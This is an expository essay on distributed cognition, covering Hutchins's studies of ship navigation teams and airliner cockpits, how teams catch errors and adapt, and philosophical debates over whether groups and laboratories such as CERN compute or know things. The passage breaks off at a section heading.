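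Turning digits into lines also helps the team catch errors. Seifert and Hutchins found that observers often treat a bearing as three digits to read off a scale, although they know what it is for. An observer who does this can report a bearing towards the wrong side of the harbour without noticing. The plotter has to turn the number back into a direction, so he can more easily see that it makes no sense.

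All the teams Seifert and Hutchins watched did their job satisfactorily. The teams made errors at surprisingly high rates, but they caught and corrected nearly every one before it went any further, so the finished position fixes didn't show how many there had been.

### How a cockpit keeps track of its speeds

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To land, the crew has to slow down and extend the flaps and slats, movable surfaces that make the wing larger and give it more lift. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Below that speed, the aircraft gets dangerously close to a stall. Hutchins (1995), in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, follows these speeds through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80.

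About half an hour before landing, when the crew is not too busy, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, he opens a booklet of cards at the page for 122,000. The page lists a minimum speed of 227 knots with no slats or flaps extended, 177 with only the slats out, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. He puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to the right places around the rim of his own airspeed dial.

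Later, as the needle falls towards the marker at 227, the pilot who is flying calls for the slats and the other pilot moves the handle. Neither has to recall or even read the number 227, but both have to know what each marker means. Hutchins says the cockpit has remembered the speeds, because it created a record and later used it to organise the crew's actions.

Information changes form in the cockpit as it does on the ship. A separate orange marker shows the target speed on the final approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so a pilot who sees the needle pointing at any part of it knows the speed is within five knots of the target. An engineer told Hutchins that the specification for the similar marker on the Boeing 757 and 767 did not give the width of the base. If the speed is off, the pilot who is not flying says something like "five knots fast", which the other pilot can hear while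 looking elsewhere.

Hutchins had watched crews on more than 100 flights, but his account is simplified and based on an airline's manual rather than on particular landings. It explains how the arrangement is supposed to work. He says he never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. Crews do occasionally miss such items, sometimes with fatal results.

The pilots compare the markers on each dial with the other dial and with the card. If the first pilot had mistakenly opened the booklet at 112,000 pounds, both dials would still agree with the card and with each other, but every speed would be too low because they were all copied from the same wrong entry. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the display. This takes only a glance, since the card normally sits a few inches below the display.

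### When more communication makes a group worse

If one pilot has copied the other's dial setting, agreement between the two dials is poor evidence that the setting is right. Agreement between people's opinions can be poor evidence for a similar reason. Hutchins explored this with computer simulations of groups trying to interpret a situation. Each member is a connectionist network, a set of simple units that strengthen or weaken one another until they settle into a stable pattern. The stable patterns correspond to rival interpretations. Once a network has settled on one, it tends to keep it despite new evidence, so it shows confirmation bias.

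Hutchins then let the networks influence one another. As he made them more persuasive with each run, they moved quickly in clusters to the available interpretations and then responded very little to further evidence. A group in very close communication could therefore be more biased than any of its members. Networks that did not communicate reached a variety of interpretations when they had different starting points or access to different evidence. Passages from his chapter appear in the blog post *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020).

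Silence doesn't solve the problem either, because the group usually has to act on one interpretation. It could let one member decide for everybody. But a second extract, *Communications’ Role in Hierarchy* (2020), points out that if the others never get to put their views to that member, the group gains nothing from their wider search.

Hutchins was cautious about applying this to people. Asked whether human communication could ever be rich enough to have such an effect, he answered "perhaps". He cites an experiment by Robert Buckhout in which witnesses to the same crime described a suspect together. Their joint descriptions were more complete than the individual ones but contained significantly more false details.

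In later models, too, quick agreement can harm a group. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning*, simulated groups that learned better with a moderate amount of confirmation bias because it slowed them down. Bias is harmful in Hutchins's model, unlike in theirs, but in both a group suffers when it settles too soon. Goldstone and colleagues (2023) also found in simulations that useful beliefs spread best when people explore alternatives a moderate amount. All these results come from simulated agents and depend on what the modeller counts as communication.

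The third line works as a check only if the observers report what they see. If one observer heard the other bearings, guessed where the lines would cross and adjusted his own number to fit, the triangle formed by the three lines would shrink, but the fix would be no better. Yet Seifert and Hutchins find that team members catch many errors by watching and overhearing one another. So hearing each other's results helps, provided that people don't let those results influence their own readings.

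### Is "the team computes" a figure of speech?

Hutchins attributes perception, memory and confirmation bias to the navigation team. The sociologist Graham Button thinks this vocabulary adds nothing. In a review of *Cognition in the Wild*, Button (1997) praises the description of navigation but argues that a reader could remove all the cognitive science without harming the description. For example, "the observer tells the recorder the bearing" seems to convey everything that "the system propagates a representational state" does. Button adds that sociologists had long studied how people coordinate their work and had their own accounts of it.

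Button returned to the subject in *Against 'distributed cognition'* (2008). A blog post on that article, *as against distributed cognition or* (2016), reports that he distrusts the computational picture of the mind and thinks that extending it to the wider world compounds the mistake. Words like "memory" and "plan" have acquired technical meanings as well as their everyday ones. On this view, "the cockpit remembers" sounds like a discovery only because people confuse the two meanings.

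Hutchins argues that symbol processing literally describes what a navigation team does with its numbers and lines, because people were following rules for handling written symbols long before there were computers. In his view, the description became a metaphor when cognitive scientists applied it to the inside of the head. *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* repeats his charge that this was a category error. The sociologist Bruno Latour, another reviewer in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, welcomed the claim that computers may be good models of social systems and poor models of minds. But Hutchins's argument, if right, establishes only that the team literally computes, and few people would say that a pocket calculator thinks because it computes.

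Several philosophers accept that the team computes but deny that it thinks. Blomberg says that Adams and Aizawa see Hutchins's work as a theory of naturally occurring computation, not of cognition. Rupert argues that a group could have a mind only if the representations it used were mental ones. The digits in a bearing log are conventional signs that prompt thoughts in the people who read them. The philosopher Ronald Giere calls the team a cognitive system because it produces knowledge, but he says the knowledge of the ship's position is in the heads of the plotter and perhaps one or two others. Blomberg also questions where Hutchins draws the boundary of a system. Hutchins puts it where interaction between the parts becomes sparse, but the telephone circuit in the middle of the team carries only a few words and digits.

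The best reply is that a description of the whole team predicts things that descriptions of its members leave out. Suppose each bearing has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong. With three bearings per fix, about one fix in seven will contain a bad bearing, which is nearly three bad fixes an hour if the team takes 20. From the individual error rates alone, we would expect the ship to be misplaced that often. To explain why it isn't, we also need to know that the bearing lines form a triangle, that the plotter thinks in directions, and that other people are listening.

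Novices start by taking bearings and move on to recording and plotting, so the people who receive the numbers have already done the earlier work and know how it goes wrong. Hutchins argues that this overlap lets the team carry on when one member fails, and AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper of his, treats that as his central point. We can also expect the team to be fragile under a heavy workload, because each person is more likely to slip and has less time to notice other people's slips. The number of uncaught errors can therefore rise faster than the total number of errors.

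Hollan and colleagues describe how aircraft makers replaced the round airspeed dial with a digital strip called an airspeed tape. The tape still showed the speed but lacked features that pilots had relied on. Pilots rarely think of the speed as a number and mostly judge it by the needle's position. The Boeing 737-700 brought back the dial as a picture on a screen.

Button could accept these predictions but say that they don't require talk of cognition, since everyday language can describe people checking each other's work. Someone who doubts group minds can likewise say that the predictions all follow from facts about individuals. That is true if the facts include who hears whom, who used to do whose job, and which readings come from the same compass, but listing all of those amounts to describing the team as a system. Blomberg suggests that a stronger case for group agency would need representations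 that have a function in the system without being representations for any of its members. The fix doesn't seem to contain any, because every number and line in it means something to someone on the ship.

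## Can a team with its tools improve its own way of working?

The navigation team on the *Palau* normally follows a procedure that other people designed long ago, but it once had to find a new one quickly. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) argues that the team arrived at a good procedure before any member knew what it was. If he is right, people and tools together can improve the way they work without anyone planning the improvement.

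While the ship was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass. A gyrocompass contains a fast-spinning wheel that settles in line with true north and is unaffected by magnetism. It keeps the scales on the observers' sights aligned with true north, so an observer can normally read a true bearing directly, such as 270 for a lighthouse due west. Without it, he can measure only a relative bearing, which is the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow. According to a US Navy text in the online library ibiblio, relative bearings suit lookouts and gunners, but plotting one also requires the ship's heading at that moment.

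### Nine additions or five

For the heading, the team had to fall back on a magnetic compass, which needs two corrections. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, and it depends on where the ship is. Deviation is the error that the ship's own iron causes, and it depends on which way the ship is pointing. Each true bearing therefore becomes a sum of four terms:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

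Corrections to the east are positive and corrections to the west are negative. If the total is more than 360, the navigator subtracts 360.

Suppose the true bearings of a lighthouse, a water tower and a pier are 270, 030 and 150. The ship's magnetic compass reads 004, the deviation is 2 degrees east and the variation is 14 degrees east. The observers report relative bearings of 250, 010 and 130. To find the lighthouse's true bearing, someone adds 4 to 250 to get 254, then adds 2 to get 256, and then adds 14 to get 270. Each landmark takes three additions, so all three take nine.

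But the last three terms are the same for every landmark as long as the ship holds its course. Adding 4, 2 and 14 takes two additions and gives 20, the ship's true heading. Each of the three relative bearings then needs one more addition, for a total of five. At a fix every three minutes, the team would do 100 additions an hour instead of 180.

The shorter method also reduces the chance of an error in a fix. If people get 2 per cent of these additions wrong, about one fix in six will contain an error with nine additions, and about one in ten with five. However, two of the five additions affect all three bearings, and an error in either turns all three lines on the chart by the same angle. If the landmarks are 2,000 yards away and evenly spaced around the ship, a shared total that is 10 degrees out produces a triangle with sides of about 1,200 yards, which a plotter could hardly miss. But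 the error stays hidden, as it does with a faulty compass, if the ship and the landmarks lie on one circle.

### Who found the solution?

The team found the shorter method only after what Hutchins describes as a rather chaotic search through different ways of doing the calculation and dividing it among themselves. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a course guide to his later book chapter on the incident, reports that the team tried 13 orderings of the terms. The order affects the work required but not the answer. Of the 24 possible orders of the four terms, only the six that leave the relative bearing until last produce the reusable total along the way.

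A team that tried orders at random would therefore soon find a suitable one. Keeping to that order is harder, because somebody must have the total ready when the next bearing arrives, and the others have to leave that part of the sum to him. The same course guide links how the calculation is organised to when data become available. If an observer calls out a relative bearing before anyone has read the compass, for example, the person doing the sum is likely to start with the number he has.

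The navigators also could not abandon the problem, because their ship had lost power in a harbour and they still needed to know its position. Bruno Latour, in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, contrasts them with the shoppers in the anthropologist Jean Lave's research, who gave up on sums they couldn't solve.

The team eventually settled into a stable arrangement that Hutchins says looks like something we would hope a designer could produce. He explains that individuals adapted to what seemed to them to be the demands of their own jobs, and that these adaptations added up to a new division of labour. He concludes that the organisation clearly discovered the solution before any of its members did. The members may have understood and learned it afterwards.

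Suppose the man nearest the compass adds the corrections to the heading while he waits for the observers, because he has nothing else to do. When the bearings come in, he already has the total, and the plotter finds it quicker to ask for that than for the separate numbers. Each has made his own job easier, and the team now does four fewer additions per fix, though no one has counted them. The arrangement would tend to last, because anyone who abandoned it would make more work for himself.

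Hutchins judges that some parts of the response came from conscious reflection, but that others, particularly the division of mental work, did not. His claim about the organisation therefore covers who did which part of the calculation, not the whole recovery. The four-term sum was not a discovery, since correcting a magnetic compass for deviation and variation is ordinary seamanship.

Even the narrower claim is hard to establish. A recording can show that nobody proposed the new division of labour aloud, but one man may have seen the advantage of the shared total and started using it without saying so. The 13 orderings suggest that there was no overall plan, though they would also fit one person's plan that the others kept disrupting. Hutchins's interpretation seems more natural for a crew under pressure, but it is based on a single incident and on inferring what people were thinking from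 what they said and did.

It is also unclear what it means for an organisation to discover something. People who take the shortest route across a lawn may wear a good path that nobody planned, and we would not usually say that they had discovered it as a group. The team did more than this, because it went through worse arrangements and kept a better one. Still, "found" may be a safer word than "discovered" if no one had yet recognised what the team had found.

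Two sociological accounts mentioned in Button's *Book Review* offer other explanations of the change. Talcott Parsons thought that people who divide up work follow shared rules defining each person's part. Harold Garfinkel looked instead at how people act so that others can see and describe what they are doing. Rules alone do not explain the incident well, since the normal roles evidently did not settle who should add which numbers. Garfinkel's approach fits better, because people who can see and hear one another's work can adjust to it without discussion. In *Robust Embodied Navigation*, Hutchins describes a later analysis of his ship navigation videos, in which he pursued the related hypothesis that a team adapts so well partly because of how its members use their bodies. None of these explanations requires a group mind, but they are still about the group, because no single member's reasons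 account for the result.

### Learning from mistakes

Crew turnover also disturbs a team, though more slowly than a breakdown. Experienced sailors leave and beginners replace them, and Seifert and Hutchins argue that this makes some error inevitable. Sailors can learn to read a bearing at school, but they mostly learn to work together on the job. The team therefore has to train navigators while it fixes the ship's position.

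*Learning from Error* gives no counts of the teams' many mistakes, so its finding that they corrected virtually all of them is a judgement based on close observation and recordings. Readers can't use it to calculate how much better one arrangement is than another. The study's value is in explaining how the corrections happen.

Seifert and Hutchins list four conditions for detecting an error. Someone must have access to the error or some sign of it, know enough about the process to expect a different result, and pay attention. They also need a suitable perspective, since people in different jobs notice different things about the same number. If an observer reports the water tower's bearing as 040 when it is 030, the plotter has access to the error because he receives the number. He knows from the other lines roughly where this one should go. He will pay attention because he needs the number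 to draw the line, and he has a suitable perspective because his job requires him to think of the number as a direction.

Promotion helps the person who receives mistakes understand how they arose, because sailors move through the jobs in the same order as the bearings do. If careers ran the other way, with beginners at the chart and veterans at the sights, the observers might make fewer mistakes, but the beginners at the chart would know little about what caused them. Seifert and Hutchins say that nothing about such systems requires careers to follow the data, and that apparently nobody intended it. Like the division of labour after the breakdown, it seems to be a good arrangement that nobody designed for the purpose.

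According to the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of Hutchins's study, this progression also allows staff to supervise and advise those below them. To do that well, they have to work out why someone went wrong. In one example from Seifert and Hutchins, the ship is directly west of the harbour entrance at noon, and someone asks a novice how far west it can go and still be back by 1600. He measures how far the ship travels in an hour and marks off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor objects that the ship can't go that far west and be back by 1600.

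If the ship is 10 miles out and travels at 10 knots, the novice's mark is 40 miles from the harbour. The ship would get there at 1500 and get home at 1900. The right method is to subtract the hour it would take to return from the present position, which leaves three hours, and go west for half of that. The ship then turns round at 1330, 25 miles out, and gets back at 1600. The novice correctly turned time into distance but used all four hours for the return journey. Someone who sees this can correct that one step instead of explaining everything from the beginning, as they would have to if they knew only that the answer was wrong.

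Other people within earshot can learn from the correction too. *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, UC San Diego's guide to the book's chapter on learning, discusses why some error might be better than none. One reason is that a mistake shows what a beginner still needs to learn, which a run of correct readings may not. The guide also describes how experienced navigators shape tasks so that people who know almost nothing can start doing useful work. An expert may do the difficult parts and prompt a novice to do the easy ones, an arrangement called scaffolding.

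Correcting a mistake doesn't always teach the person who made it. Sometimes the person who catches it only complains or tells the other to do better, because he has his own job to finish before the next position fix. Giving every beginner a personal instructor would solve this, but two people would then be doing one person's work. Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the team without doing any of its calculations. He is free to notice mistakes, but the team loses a skilled worker, and he may notice a wrong number much later than someone using it would.

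Seifert and Hutchins also suggest redesigning the equipment. The observers' display showed only part of the compass scale. A full 360-degree circle might remind them that a bearing is a direction, which would help them catch more of their own mistakes. But an observer who knows roughly what he ought to see may be more likely to see it, so his reading would be a weaker check on the others. Unlike the change after the breakdown, this proposal came from people who were studying how the whole team operated rather than doing the work.

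### Tools as stored solutions

The slowest improvements happen between generations. Surveyors measure magnetic variation and publish it on charts. A crew can turn its ship through a series of headings in advance, compare the compass with known directions and record the differences, called deviation, in a table. A navigator who loses the gyrocompass can then look up variation and deviation, two of the four terms in the sum. The quick improvisation on the *Palau* relied on work that people who were not there had done much more slowly.

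The chart also contains an older solution, which Gerardus Mercator published in 1569 as a world map on which any straight line crosses every meridian at the same angle. To find a steady course between two places, a navigator can lay a ruler between them and measure the angle, without knowing how Mercator worked out the map's spacing. Bazerman, in his part of Keller and Bazerman's symposium, says that a navigation team's actions make sense only in light of what people have built over centuries into its tools, symbols and way of organising people.

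People have changed the harbour as well as the instruments. Latour observes in Keller and Bazerman that engineers and mapmakers put landmarks on Point Loma, at the entrance to San Diego harbour, because of the map. An observer who matches a landmark to a symbol on the chart therefore relies on the people who made the two match. Latour makes this point to criticise Hutchins, who he thinks sometimes treats the world outside the ship as simply there.

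Stored solutions need updating. Magnetic north moves, so an old chart gives the wrong variation unless the navigator corrects it for the years since the survey. Stored solutions also restrict what a crew can change. Bazerman notes that people in such a system mostly fit into existing roles, and that even the procedures the team improvised after the breakdown soon became routine.

### Better at the job, or better at improving it?

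On the definition used here, the *Palau*'s team was an improver, since it made its own method work better. This does not show that the team was an upgraded improver, whose capacity to make further improvements had increased. When the gyrocompass worked, the crew needed no additions to get true bearings, so reducing the additions from nine to five recovered only part of an ability that the ship had lost. The saving would no longer matter once engineers repaired the gyrocompass. If nobody had understood the new arrangement well enough to teach it, the next crew to lose its gyrocompass would have to search for a better method again.

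Training has a similar limit. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that learning from errors can offset the loss of skill when experienced people leave. This keeps a team competent despite constant turnover, but it does not make each generation better than the last at training the next. One improvement could lead to others if it makes a calculation easier, because people then have more attention for one another's mistakes and learn more from the extra corrections. The studies do not measure whether this happens.

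In all these cases, the task of establishing where the ship is stays the same. Improvements that build on one another are most likely to be found in charts and instruments, since a surveyor uses existing instruments to make a better chart. But Hutchins studied a crew that used charts, not the people who made them. Latour expects defenders of the traditional view to object that what is true of quartermasters need not be true of Galileo or Mercator, whose work went into the tools.

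## Does scientific research work in the same way?

A quartermaster plotting a ship's position applies existing knowledge, while a scientist tries to produce new knowledge. In his review for Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Latour expects the objection that "higher minds" such as Thales, Galileo and Mercator did the difficult thinking, which depends on this difference. His notes similarly mention that recognising a bird as a mockingbird takes different skills from establishing that there is a new species of mockingbird.

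Latour thinks Hutchins should have answered this objection, and could have done so with help from the history and sociology of science. He notes that the Science Studies group at Hutchins's own university worked about 200 metres from the Cognitive Science building. Latour himself answers that discovery is distributed too: "Laboratories think, communities discover, disciplines progress, instruments see, not individual minds." He argues that an isolated scientist saying "eureka" makes no more sense than one sailor saying "I compute".

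The review gives this answer with little argument, and the answer combines two claims. The first is that discoveries depend on instruments and colleagues. An admirer of Galileo can accept this, since Galileo needed a telescope to see the moons of Jupiter. The second claim, that individuals do not make discoveries, does not follow, because one person may still have been the first to understand what the spots of light were. Even if both claims are true, research might be distributed differently from navigation. A navigation team knows in advance what a position fix looks like and which steps lead to one, whereas researchers often don't know what their result will look like or how to reach it.

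### What Giere saw at the cyclotron

In the mid-1980s, before he had heard of distributed cognition, Giere spent a good deal of time watching physicists work at Indiana University's cyclotron. The machine is used to investigate the structure of heavy nuclei by firing light ions, such as hydrogen, at them. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, Giere recalls taking care to photograph each instrument without other instruments or people in the picture. He later decided that this was completely mistaken, because he needed to understand how the instruments and people worked together.

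Faculty members who had helped design an experiment usually monitored the incoming data. Other laboratory employees looked after the detectors, and technicians kept the accelerator tuned. Giere concludes that "Who is gathering the data?" is a badly framed question, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and people gather the data together. As on Hutchins's ship, differences in rank and role are part of how the system works.

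One step people still did themselves was judging whether a theory fitted the data. At a light table in a corner of the control room, a physicist could lay one sheet of graph paper over another and see how closely the data points followed the predicted curve. The overlaid sheets let the physicist compare two sets of numbers by eye, much as pencil lines let the plotter judge bearings by eye.

Giere also gives an example that a solitary thinker could work through. The thinker draws a square with sides of length *a* + *b* and marks the point on each side where *a* ends and *b* begins. Joining the four points makes a tilted square inside the first, with sides of length *c*, and leaves a right-angled triangle in each corner. The area of the large square is (*a* + *b*)², or *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*². It is also *c*² plus four triangles of ½*ab* each, or *c*² + 2*ab*. Taking 2*ab* from both leaves *a*²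 + *b*² = *c*², which is Pythagoras's theorem. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 4, the large square has an area of 49, the triangles take up 24, and the remaining 25 is the square of 5. Giere holds that the drawing is essential to this reasoning. That may be too strong, since a practised mathematician could picture it, but the example suggests that Thales or Galileo, working alone, may also have relied on things outside his head.

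If instruments and paper belong to the system, it is hard to say where the system ends. The cyclotron ran on electricity from a power station that burned coal from the western United States. Giere excludes the coal mines because the electricity only allows the machine to produce results, whereas the person who keeps the beam steady affects what the results are. If the laboratory sent its data to a computer at the University of Montana for processing, that computer would be part of the system. Asking whether a part affects the results works well for parts designed to do so. But Giere is inclined to include anything that affects them, designed or not, so a power station whose uneven supply blurred the beam would seem to count too.

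### When most of the work is not computation

Giere's *The Role of Computation in Scientific Cognition* extends Hutchins's account to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's collider makes particles collide at very high energies in a circular tunnel 27 kilometres long. The ATLAS detector, which records what comes out of the collisions, is 44 metres wide and weighs 7,000 tons. Giere imagines 100 people running the equipment to get data on the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle that theory had predicted but nobody had observed when he was writing. However many people took part, they could not get these data without the machines.

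Giere disagrees with Hutchins about what the machines are doing. On the ship, a bearing soon becomes a string of digits, which the team passes from one medium to another. In the detector, almost everything between the collision and the final image is an ordinary physical process, with no symbols or rules for changing them. Giere compares it to a ball dropped from a height *h*. After *t* seconds its height is roughly *h* − ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, but the ball falls without calculating this. He therefore describes such experiments as hybrids of physical processes, computers and people. The difference from navigation is partly one of degree. A bearing also begins as light passing through a telescope, but far more of the experiment takes place before anything like a symbol appears.

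At the other end, people interpret the output, and Giere stresses that no one person does this alone. Some know the hardware, others the imaging software or the theory, and they have to discuss the results before they can agree on what the experiment found.

### Collaborations at CERN

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina did fieldwork among the physicists at CERN. In *How Superorganisms Change*, she reports that they use "collaboration" for the people and "experiment" for the people together with their detector. Physics institutes around the world pool their money, staff and skills to form a collaboration, which may last up to twenty years. No contract binds the institutes, which at most sign a document of understanding with no legal force.

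She found that these large groups coordinated their work without a central body issuing orders. Much of the timing depended on the detector, whose parts needed particular work at particular times. The physicists also reported constantly to one another on the state of the equipment, the progress of measurements and simulations, and the methods other experiments were using. Anyone who followed these reports could see what needed doing next. People on a ship's bridge work close enough together to overhear each other, but a collaboration has to organise talks to get the same benefit.

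Knorr Cetina compares an experiment to a superorganism, the biologists' term for a colony of social insects that functions as a unit. She qualifies the comparison because a physicist can leave and may even earn more elsewhere, while a honeybee cannot survive outside its colony. Physicists also have careers of their own, so a collaboration has to find dissertation topics for students and help its members get jobs.

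Knorr Cetina (1999) goes further in her later book, *Epistemic Cultures*, which compares high-energy physics with molecular biology. In passages that Giere quotes, she says that in molecular biology a person is still the epistemic subject, meaning the one who knows, but in high-energy physics the experiment has taken that place. Her evidence includes how physicists name experiments and share authorship, which she thinks reflects the fact that no individual or small group could have produced the results. Giere agrees about how the physicists produce knowledge but thinks she misplaces the contrast with biology, because even a biologist working alone with one instrument is part of a distributed system, though not a collective one.

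### Models built as part of the reasoning

Nancy Nersessian, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, led a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that studied biomedical engineering laboratories, where the equipment is smaller and researchers rebuild it more often. Researchers in one laboratory wanted to know how the force of flowing blood affects the cells that line an artery. They could not control this force inside a living body, so they built a flow loop, a device that pumps liquid over cells at a chosen rate. They also grew tubes of living tissue to stand in for the artery wall.

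Nersessian regards such devices as physical models that researchers reason with. A researcher builds a guess about arteries into the model, runs it, examines the cells, and changes either the guess or the model. The device produces the flow's effect on the cells, so nobody has to predict it. People still decide which features of an artery to reproduce and whether a result would hold in a body. This last judgement has no real equivalent on the ship, where a plotter can check a bearing against a chart that is already reliable. The researchers are building their model because nobody has a good enough account of the artery to check it against.

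In another laboratory, researchers grew rat neurons in a dish fitted with electrodes and wanted to train them. The neurons kept firing in bursts across the whole dish, which the researchers treated as noise. One of them built a computer simulation of the dish and could watch activity spread through it, which was impossible with the living cells. The simulated bursts followed recognisable patterns. The group found a way to track these patterns and used it to train the real neurons.

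### Who knows the result?

Knorr Cetina and Giere agree that cognition in large experiments is distributed, but disagree about whether anything other than a person can know the result. Knorr Cetina says that the talk running through an experiment gives it "a sort of consciousness", which is public because every participant can follow it. Giere prefers a definition on which a distributed activity can be cognitive while only individuals have agency. Brown, in *Science as socially distributed cognition*, calls this the more cautious definition. Giere suggests reporting a result impersonally, as in "This experiment has shown that…", so nobody has to look for a special kind of knower. The scientists who understand how reliable the equipment and their colleagues are can then claim to know the result for themselves.

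Giere (2008) takes a similar view of responsibility, rejecting Allan Hanson's proposal to distribute moral responsibility among all the people and artifacts that bring about an outcome. An object can be necessary to an outcome without being responsible for it. For example, if a loose cable led a collaboration of physicists to publish a false result, the physicists would still have to correct it.

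Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, argues that this position is unstable, using Giere's example of the Hubble Space Telescope. He divides the work into four steps:

1. The telescope captures data.
2. It transmits them to Earth.
3. Other equipment puts them into a form that people can use.
4. The data become knowledge.

Vaesen argues that if only people can know things, the fourth step happens in the astronomer, so one part of the system produces the knowledge that the whole system was supposed to produce. It would then be simpler to describe two systems, a telescope that supplies data and a person who turns the data into knowledge, which is the traditional picture that Giere wanted to replace.

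The argument shows that Giere cannot easily say both that the whole system produces knowledge and that people do all the knowing. It is less clear that the astronomer's step can stand alone, because the telescope's reliability is part of what justifies her belief. Vaesen replies that depending on something does not make it part of the same system. Defenders of embedded cognition say the same about Otto's notebook, and the telescope example has not brought the two sides closer.

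In *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, Uygun Tunç (2023) criticizes Knorr Cetina's alternative for attributing consciousness and self-knowledge to experiments without arguing that they have either. Uygun Tunç also discusses an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird, who defends collective knowledge. A physicist and a mathematician work separately. One establishes that *p* is true, the other that if *p* is true then so is *q*, and an assistant publishes *q* as they had arranged. Bird says that the team knows *q* although neither researcher does. Uygun Tunç replies that nothing in the example would change if both researchers were dead, so there is little reason to think that a team believes anything.

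She separates producing knowledge from possessing it. A collaboration produces a result that no member could have produced alone, and under certain conditions individual members can then know it. Otherwise, she says, we would have to accept that either nobody or only a collective entity learns anything from the most successful collaborations in science. This seems the most plausible of the three positions, and it fits the ship, where the whole team produces the fix and the plotter knows it. The dispute continues in *Cognición distribuida* (Consiglio and Martínez Manrique, 2021), which argues that some critics have misread Giere but also presents two recent attempts to say when it is reasonable to attribute mental properties to a whole system.

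### Instruments that change the next question

The clearest difference between research and navigation holds under all of these positions on agency. A ship's crew keeps answering the same question, whereas laboratories build instruments that let them ask new ones, then use the answers to design the next instruments. In one small example, researchers built the simulated dish of neurons to understand the bursts, and the patterns they found gave them a new way of working with living cells.

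Knorr Cetina describes the same process on a much larger scale. Collaborations plan the next generation of detectors while still running the current one, and a new collaboration sometimes forms before the old one has disbanded. She argues that physicists reach agreement less by debating finished results than by deciding what to build. Physicists make their most important choices when a new collaboration begins, because these choices shape the equipment and determine what data it can produce. She cites the physicist Roy Schwitters, who directed the plan for a giant collider in Texas, as saying that the equipment wins the prizes.

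Giere applies this idea to the whole of modern science. He argues that people's natural cognitive abilities have not changed much since well before the scientific revolution, and that we know so much more now because we have built artifacts that make us parts of more capable systems. These artifacts include symbolic tools such as Cartesian coordinates and calculus as well as telescopes and microscopes. This would also answer the objection about Galileo and Mercator, since they too would have been building on earlier tools. But Giere offers this account as an interpretation and does not try to measure how much each kind of tool contributed. He admits in his earlier paper that the account leaves open why so many of these tools appeared when they did.

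New instruments restrict research as well as extending it. Giere notes that a low-energy cyclotron can measure some properties of heavy nuclei very precisely but is of little use for studying elementary particles. The researchers with the flow loop could alter their model when a result puzzled them, whereas the designers of a large detector have to use results from previous detectors to decide what is worth looking for, many years before the last results arrive.

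## Does a tool strengthen the thinker or change the task?

Giere credits the growth of scientific knowledge to artifacts and thinks people's natural abilities have stayed much the same. Hutchins had already argued for a similar view from a much smaller case, how a navigator calculates a ship's speed. Suppose the ship covers 1,500 yards in the three minutes between two position fixes. The navigator can calculate its speed in at least four ways, which make very different demands on him.

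### Four ways to find a ship's speed

On paper, he rearranges the formula distance = speed × time to get speed = distance ÷ time. Navigators measure a ship's speed in knots, or nautical miles per hour, so he also has to convert yards to nautical miles and minutes to hours. *Time, Speed, and Distance Basics*, a US Navy training text, treats a nautical mile as 2,000 yards. Dividing 1,500 by 2,000 gives 0.75 nautical miles, and dividing 3 by 60 gives 0.05 hours. He then divides 0.75 by 0.05 and gets 15 knots. This method requires him to remember a formula and two conversion factors, rearrange an equation, plan three divisions and keep the decimal point in the right place.

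A calculator does the three divisions, but the user must still decide what to divide by what. If he mistakenly divides the time by the distance, it displays 0.067 instead of 15, and if he multiplies them, it displays 0.0375, without warning him of either error. Kennebec Captain's *Nautical Slide Rule* (2009), a mariner's blog post, quotes Hutchins's estimate that the calculation takes many tens of steps either on paper or with a calculator, counting each written symbol or key press as one step.

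A nautical slide rule has scales for distance, time and speed on rotating discs. The navigator sets 1,500 yards against 3 minutes and reads 15 from the speed scale. The scales are logarithmic, so turning a disc adds or subtracts logarithms, which multiplies or divides the numbers themselves. The maker placed the marks to account for the units. A nomogram, a chart of printed scales, works in a similar way with a ruler laid across it. With either device the navigator can still misread a number, but he can't multiply distance by time by accident, because the scales only allow the correct relation between the three quantities. Instead of doing algebra and division, he finds two numbers, lines them up and reads a third.

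The three-minute rule doesn't need an instrument. The navigator takes the distance in yards that the ship covers in three minutes and drops two zeros, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. The rule treats a nautical mile as 2,000 yards, so a ship moving at one knot covers 100 yards in three minutes, a twentieth of an hour. Anyone who says the distance as "fifteen hundred" has almost said the answer. The rule works only for three-minute intervals, since a ship that took four minutes to cover 1,500 yards would be doing only 11.25 knots. But the *Palau*'s team normally took a fix every three minutes, so they could usually use it. A nautical mile is really about 2,025 yards, so the true speed in the 15-knot example is nearer 14.8 knots, though any method that uses the round figure has the same error.

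Hutchins concludes, in a passage that AcaWiki quotes, that the tools turn the task into one where the answer, or the way to it, is easy to see, rather than amplifying the navigator's abilities. A navigator who drops two zeros isn't dividing or recalling a formula, so he has not become better at either. The better tools strengthen none of the abilities that the paper method required, and leave most of them unused. In a later paper, Hutchins uses the three-minute rule to explain how high-level thinking can arise from low-level abilities to perceive and move.

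The calculator does by far the most computing, yet it helps less than the slide rule, which is a disc with marks on it. Hutchins infers that what a person and a device can do together depends mainly on how the device uses the person's abilities, not on how much processing it does. Kennebec Captain, who often has to check his ship's speed at three in the morning, agrees from experience. He can recheck an answer on the slide rule at a glance, whereas with a calculator he would have to repeat the operation. By moving the dial slightly, he can also see what happens if the ship is doing 13 knots when it needs only 12. He also says few merchant ships carry the instrument, so other officers evidently manage without it.

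### The view from outside and the view of the user

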